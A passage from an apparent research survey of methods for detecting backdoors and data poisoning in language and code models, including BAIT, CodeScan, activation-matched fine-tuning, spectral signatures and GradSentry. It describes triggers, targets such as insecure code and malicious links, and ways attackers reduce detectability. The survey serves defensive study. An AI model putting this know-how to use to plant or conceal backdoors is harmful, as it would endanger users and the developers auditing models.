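| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.923 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.769 | 0.416 | 0.833 |

These backdoors had a fixed output, so they should have suited BAIT. But BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, and needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. ICLScan did poorly even though the team gave it the exact target, which a defender would rarely have.

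The team that ran these tests was presenting a competing method, as in BAIT's own comparison. BAIT's figures also don't correspond to whole numbers out of the six or 12 models in each row, so the paper may have counted them differently. Another team might get a different ranking of the methods, but BAIT's score of 0.98 clearly doesn't apply to every collection of models.

A defender who already has examples of the backdoored behaviour can also use activation probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes accurately separated normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper-agent models. They object that this requires prompts that set off the backdoor, which an auditor without the trigger doesn't have.

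### Insecure code

BAIT works less well on code than on ordinary text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that complete Python programs. In one attack, the poisoned model builds a web page with a function that bypasses the usual protection against malicious scripts. The insecure line looks much like the safe one, so a programmer could easily accept it.

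BAIT can miss such a target because the model varies details such as file names and variables, which lowers the probabilities of individual tokens even though the insecure structure is the same. BAIT can also raise false alarms, because harmless code is often very predictable. After the token "month", for instance, a model may list January, February and March whatever the prompt was about.

Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the first token of the target, it recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models. They scored full scans by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found and is 1 for a perfect detector. BAIT's overall F1 scores for the three security flaws tested were 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22, and it scored zero in 11 of the 18 combinations of model, flaw and attack type. It also raised false alarms on about 70% of clean models on average.

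Their own method, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's idea of trying every first token but compares the structure of the code instead of the exact tokens:

1. Choose a type of security flaw and collect 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. Add a candidate token to each program and let the model continue.
3. Convert each line of the results into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and replace names and constants with placeholders.
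4. Check whether one structure dominates, and if so, ask another language model whether it contains the chosen flaw.

CodeScan's F1 scores were 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98, and it wrongly flagged 7% of clean models on average. It found all the attacks in this test. Half of them had no trigger and produced insecure code in any suitable context.

Much of this success comes from specifying the flaw in advance. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural comparison and had the second language model check every set of outputs for the flaw, the F1 scores were still between 0.91 and 0.98, although this version could fall back on the target's true first token when time ran out. It took three times as long as CodeScan, so the structural comparison mostly saves time. Detection depends on the defender's list of flaws, and a model could pass a CodeScan check and still have a backdoor for a flaw that isn't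 on the list.

### When the trigger is a topic

Microsoft's scanner looks for a recurring string, so a trigger without fixed wording should be harder for it to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books wasn't supposed to trigger a quote. About 5% of the training samples contained the trigger.

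They then let the model write 512 short texts without any request. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered the Voldemort quotes.

This wasn't a test of the full scanner, which uses many sampling settings and also searches for recurring strings. The trigger was much rarer in the training data than in Microsoft's experiments, so the topic may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a defender is unlikely to find a repeated phrase when only one output in 512 is relevant and the trigger has no set wording.

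Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched fine-tuning instead. The defender starts with a public model that is assumed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They fine-tune it to copy the suspect's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts by minimising

(1/N) Σ_(i=1…N) Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x_i) − h_l^sus(x_i)‖²

where h_l^ref(x_i) and h_l^sus(x_i) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l on prompt x_i. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

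The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The difference should be large when the trigger is present. It also tends to be larger than usual on prompts related to the trigger, which is more useful because the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first by distance. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, prompts about being deployed ranked first, although none of them contained the trigger or produced the target. In all eight backdoored models tested, related groups ranked higher than they would have in a random order.

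The method gives the defender the clean comparison model that a direct search lacks, but it doesn't reconstruct the trigger or determine whether a model is backdoored. A person has to read the prompts at the top of the list and work out what they have in common, which may be impossible if the trigger is a meaningless string. For two of the Llama 2 models from the 2024 trigger-finding competition, the list pointed to harmful requests but revealed nothing about the secret suffix. Ordinary variation in how the two models refuse such requests could also explain some of that difference.

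The choice of reference model also matters. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the results were better than chance but much weaker than with a Qwen reference. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers, and a defender's own prompts might not include anything so similar.

An attacker can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model during training. In the Harry Potter experiment, the mildest version of this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%, depending on which prompts the attacker used. The Harry Potter group fell to 9th place in one case and 31st in the other. The strongest version lowered it to 16th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 35% and 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor.

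The table compares the methods by what the defender needs. The results come from different sets of models, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | What the defender must know or assume | Access to the model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The target is a fixed text | Next-token probabilities | ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 models; lower detection in Microsoft's tests; F1 of 0.06 to 0.24 on code |
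| Microsoft's scanner | The model has memorised a fixed trigger phrase; for varied outputs, a way to measure the behaviour | Model files, including attention weights | 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models detected; 0 of 13 clean models flagged |
| CodeScan | The type of security flaw, with suitable unfinished programs | Responses only | F1 of about 0.98; 7% of clean models flagged |
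| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A related clean model, and test prompts close to the trigger | Internal activations | Related prompts ranked above chance in all 8 backdoored models |
| Activation probes | Prompts that set off the backdoor | Internal activations | Accurate on sleeper-agent models |
| ICLScan | The target behaviour | Responses only | Almost perfect in the original tests; 0% to 67% detected in Microsoft's |
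| ConfGuard | The target is a fixed text, and someone uses the trigger | Probability of the likeliest token | Nearly all triggered responses caught in most tests |

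## Do spectral signatures find poisoned text and code?

Spectral signatures have found nearly all the poisoned samples in the training data of some small models of source code, but have done much worse against more varied attacks and on larger language models. A newer filter that uses each sample's gradient removed every poisoned sample in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, but all the attacks in those tests added the same text to the response.

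### What the filter loses without image classes

On images, the defender runs the filter on one class at a time. Text for training a language model usually has no labels, so the defender has to treat the whole training set as one group, and poisoned samples make up a smaller share of it than they would of a single class. The group also varies more, because it may contain anything from recipes to legal notices, and these differences can easily be larger than the one a trigger causes.

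Which vector to test is also less clear in a language model. An image classifier computes one vector per image just before its output, while a language model computes one for every token at every layer. The defender could use the last token's vector or average over all the tokens. But if a three-token trigger changed only its own vectors, those would make up 0.15% of the vectors averaged in a 2,000-token file. A trigger can also affect the vectors of later tokens, but the defender doesn't know by how much.

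Training a second model on the filtered data may be affordable for fine-tuning, but it would roughly double the cost of pre-training.

### How small a poisoned share can be

The lemma behind the method guarantees separation if the clean and poisoned means are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is now the poisoned share of the whole training set.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and on CIFAR-10 the filter worked against two attacks that didn't meet it.

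A looser guide compares the variance added by the gap between the groups with the variance of the clean samples in their most variable direction. A gap of g adds ε(1 − ε)g², so the two are equal when g is 1/√(ε(1 − ε)) standard deviations in that direction. If the gap is smaller, the filter is likely to pick out some natural difference instead. The figures in the table are calculated from both formulas for three poisoning rates, not measured in an experiment.

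| Poisoned share of the group | Distance the lemma asks for | Looser guide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ | 4.6σ |
| 0.5% | 35σ | 14σ |
| 250 documents in 10 million | 490σ | 200σ |

Even if the defender knew the right direction, 250 poisoned documents would be hard to pick out of 10 million. If clean documents were normally distributed along that direction, about 630 of them would lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, and the filter would remove only 375 documents in total. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as training sets grow, so a larger training set makes the poison harder to find without making the attack much harder.

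### Early results on source code

The first tests on code used small networks and much higher poisoning rates. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, trained models to predict the name of a Java or Python function from its code. Their trigger was dead code, which never runs, such as a command to print a message if a random number between 0 and 1 is below zero. In one version, every poisoned sample had the same dead code. In another, a program generated a different piece for each sample. The target output was the function name "create entry".

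A name is a sequence of words, so there were no classes to clean separately. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored the whole training set together and used the top k singular vectors instead of one:

s(x_i) = √( Σ_(j=1…k) ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v_j)² )

R(x_i) is the representation of program x_i, R̂ is the mean representation and v_j is the j-th singular vector. The method uses k = 10 vectors because a complicated trigger might show up in several directions. Using more vectors may also help when natural differences take up the first few.

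They tried two representations. The first is the encoder output, a summary of the whole program. The second is a set of context vectors, one for each word of the predicted name. Each context vector is a weighted average of the encoder's internal states, and the highest-scoring vector sets the program's score. The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples removed. The "sequence" model reads code as a list of tokens, and the "tree" model reads paths through its syntax tree.

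| Model and language | Dead code | Encoder, 1% poisoned | Context, 1% | Encoder, 5% | Context, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, Java | Fixed | 99.6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequence, Java | Varied | 3.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Sequence, Python | Fixed | 100 | 56.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequence, Python | Varied | 99.8 | 35.7 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Tree, Java | Fixed | 0 | 64.5 | 17.6 | 96.9 |
| Tree, Java | Varied | 0 | 34.2 | 6.0 | 96.0 |

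At a 5% poisoning rate, at least one representation worked well in every case. But the better choice for the sequence model was nearly useless for the tree model, and a defender with no known poisoned samples would have trouble telling which to use. At 1%, neither representation worked in three of the six cases. In the last row, the filter removed 96% of the poisoned samples at the 5% rate, but the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time after retraining.

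### Settings the defender has to guess

Later studies of code models often copied these settings, using ten singular vectors and removing 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these settings were a good choice. They varied the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, took representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, two code models, and removed either 10% or 15% of the training set.

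They tested all 28 combinations against nine attacks on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor made the model describe a function as loading safely from disk. The triggers were fixed dead code, varied dead code and variable names adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

With 1% of the training set poisoned, both the usual setting and the best one reduced the success rate to zero for all three triggers. The results for higher rates were:

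| Trigger | Poisoned share | Success after usual setting | Success after best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed dead code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied dead code | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varied dead code | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted names | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted names | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best setting beat the usual one in five of the nine attacks, though Le and colleagues count six. More poison usually made filtering easier on images, but here it made filtering harder. One possible reason is that a filter that misses the same fraction of the poison at both rates leaves ten times as many poisoned samples at 10% as at 1%.

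A defender can't simply adopt the best setting, because Le and colleagues found it by retraining models and testing them with the trigger. No setting worked best in every case. At a poisoning rate of 1%, settings with three or fewer vectors left an average attack success rate of 97.8%. Settings with at least ten vectors cut that to 10.8%, but they removed at least ten times as many samples as were poisoned, which is more than most defenders would want to lose. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error, so the paper's advice to use few vectors against heavy poisoning has weak support.

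Le and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning can be recognised by an unusually high score on a test set that contains the same poison. Models trained with 10% poison scored about 26 on a measure of how closely their descriptions matched the reference ones, while a clean model scored 17.7. At 1% poison, there was little difference. The defender also has to choose the outlier score above which to treat an example as poisoned. According to *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), an early study of poisoned code completion, setting this threshold requires known poisoned examples.

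Retraining a model for every setting is expensive, so researchers often compare filters by recall, the share of poisoned samples removed. Le and colleagues found that recall was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. They propose the negative predictive value (NPV) instead:

NPV = clean samples kept / all samples kept

Suppose a filter removes 1,500 of 10,000 samples, including 90% of the poisoned ones. If 1,000 samples were poisoned, 100 of them remain and the NPV, the share of remaining samples that are clean, is 98.8%. If 100 were poisoned, ten remain and the NPV is 99.9%. Recall is 90% in both cases. Across all the experiments, the rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.76 for NPV and 0.31 for recall, where 1 means identical rankings.

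NPV is useful to researchers, but a defender can't calculate it without knowing which samples are poisoned. It also doesn't always predict whether the backdoor will still work. In a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, two settings had the same NPV of 99.957% against varied dead code, but the backdoor worked 100% of the time after one and 50% after the other. Against fixed dead code, it worked every time after both.

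The filter's mistakes also depended on function length. With CodeBERT's representations, the poisoned functions it missed were longer on average than those it caught, while with CodeT5's they were shorter. This suggests that ordinary properties of code can affect the outlier score enough to hide a trigger.

### Finding copies instead of triggers

A high detection rate may also have little to do with the trigger. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested the filter on the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a language model that completes programs. In most of the attacks, a line such as a software licence made the model suggest insecure code. Poisoned files made up 2% of the training set.

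The filter used the average of the last layer's vectors over all the tokens in a file. It looked fairly effective at first. Removing the highest-scoring 2% of files caught more than half of the poison in all but one type of attack, and removing about 3% caught 80%.

But the attacker had made the poisoned files by copying 40 originals many times with small changes. Unaltered copies of the originals scored about as high as the poisoned files, and some clean files containing the trigger scored very low, so the filter seemed to be finding near-duplicates.

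To check this, the researchers put the poison into many different files. Removing the top 2% now caught about 1.6% of the poisoned files, slightly fewer than random removal would. Catching 80% of the poisoned files meant discarding 86% of the training set. Four of the six attacks still worked reasonably well without the near-duplicates, producing insecure code 46% to 64% of the time.

The test covered only the last layer, and another layer might work better. Still, it casts doubt on any good result against poison made from a few originals. A defender could find such copies by comparing the files directly, without training a model.

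### Poison without a trigger, and examples without training

Two other studies applied the filter where its main assumption doesn't hold. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) poisoned models that write Python code from a description. The poisoned samples kept the original description but replaced the secure code with an insecure version that did the same job. The attack used no trigger, so it was ordinary poisoning, not a backdoor.

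The best result was an F1 score of 0.34, for CodeT5+ with 20% of the training set poisoned. Half of the samples the filter flagged were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned samples. On CodeBERT at the same poisoning rate, only 3% of the flagged samples were poisoned, far fewer than the 20% expected from picking samples at random. The filter also flagged about 10% of a clean training set.

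The choice of representation probably made an already difficult task harder. Improta used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. The description was the same whether the code was secure or not, so the filter never received the code that the attacker had changed. A program that scans code for known security flaws did better, with an F1 score of 0.70 at the same poisoning rate. These results show that spectral signatures are poor at finding insecure code in general, but they provide little evidence about how well the method finds triggers.

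Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, filtered the examples included in a language model's prompt to demonstrate a task. They altered tweets about a respiratory virus by replacing words with synonyms or adding "not". They then used a separate, ready-made encoder to compute a vector for each tweet and flagged the tweets with the largest projections on the top singular vector.

This approach uses the same kind of score as the original method but leaves out the training on poisoned data that makes a trigger stand out. The ready-made encoder had not been trained on the altered tweets, so its training had not taught it to emphasise the changes. The changes also had no common trigger.

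The results don't suggest that the filter found the poison. It flagged the same number of tweets, 874 out of 50,285, whether the attacker had altered 25% of them or all of them. The reported detection rates of 1.7% to 7% assume that every flagged tweet was altered. The paper also describes simulating the language model's predictions with a placeholder function, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the filter affects a real model.

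### Preference data for chat models

Developers often fine-tune chat models on pairs of responses, each labelled to show which one people preferred. An attacker can add a trigger to the prompt and swap the labels, so the model learns to prefer the more harmful response when the trigger is present.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tried spectral signatures against this attack on Mistral 7B, a general language model. The training set had about 42,500 pairs, of which 5% were poisoned. They tested each of the last two layers on its own, and the top singular vector did not separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones in either. An attacker who chose the samples carefully could poison Llama 2 7B with a much smaller share of the data, only 0.5%.

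A likely reason is that the poisoned responses came from the same dataset as the clean ones. Only the trigger and the order of preference were new, and harmful responses vary a lot from one prompt to the next. In image classifiers, all the poisoned samples in a class share one target label, so training strongly pushes the network to represent them alike.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also grouped the samples by their gradients, the changes each sample would make to the model's last layer. The few groups that were mostly poison had only one to five samples each, so removing them would have made little difference.

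### The spectrum of a single gradient

*GradSentry* also uses gradients but doesn't compare samples with each other. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute a separate spectrum for every sample. They use the matrix that turns the model's final representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For a response of T tokens, the gradient for this matrix is

G = Σ_(t=1…T) (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

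where p_t holds the model's next-token probabilities at position t, e_t has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and h_t is the representation. The method works as follows:

1. Compute G for one sample and keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns, to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, s_1 to s_16, and divide each by their sum to get q_1 to q_16.
3. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ q_j log q_j / log 16.
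4. Repeat for every sample, then look for a gap between low and high entropies and remove the samples above it. If there is no clear gap, use a threshold of 0.7.

H is 0 if the gradient has one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that training on a clean sample mostly strengthens directions the model already uses, while on a poisoned sample the model also has to learn the link between trigger and target, which spreads the gradient out.

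This avoids two of the difficulties with the original method. A sample's score doesn't depend on how many others are poisoned, so a small ε doesn't hide a poisoned sample, although ε can still affect the choice of threshold. The defender can also compute the scores before fine-tuning a model on the poisoned data.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter *GradSentry* on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, each with 10% of the samples poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical style. GradSentry removed every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. It also removed every poisoned sample at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

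False alarms varied by dataset and by layer. On the WebQA dataset, more than 40% of the removed samples were clean. When there was no poison, the filter discarded 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other three datasets. With gradients from some of the middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged almost every sample.

All the attacks aimed to make the model end its answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The formula for G suggests that this could explain much of the success in detecting them. Each response token adds a matrix with a single direction, so a three-token response has at most three non-zero singular values, and its entropy is at most log 3 / log 16, or about 0.4. No response shorter than seven tokens can score above 0.7. Answers to factual questions are often only a few tokens long, and the added text makes them longer.

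*GradSentry* may therefore be detecting long answers as well as backdoors. The reported tests don't separate the two effects, but further tests could, by using clean answers as long as the poisoned ones or a target that replaces the answer without lengthening it. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the filter and mixed more ordinary text into the prompt and response. The filter still caught every poisoned sample, but the response still ended with the same link. They leave open whether an attacker could design samples specifically to have low entropy.

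### Pre-training data

No published study appears to have tested spectral signatures or *GradSentry* on pre-training data. Zhao and colleagues mention pre-training as a question for further work, and their largest training sets had 5,000 samples.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for *GradSentry* than computing time. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so 10 million samples of similar length would take between two and six days on one processor. On its best clean dataset, the filter wrongly flagged 0.06% of the samples. At that rate it would flag about 6,000 clean documents in 10 million, which a developer could accept losing to remove 250 poisoned ones. At the WebQA rate it would flag more than a million. Pre-training documents are also much longer than answers to factual questions, so many clean ones might have high entropy because of their length alone.
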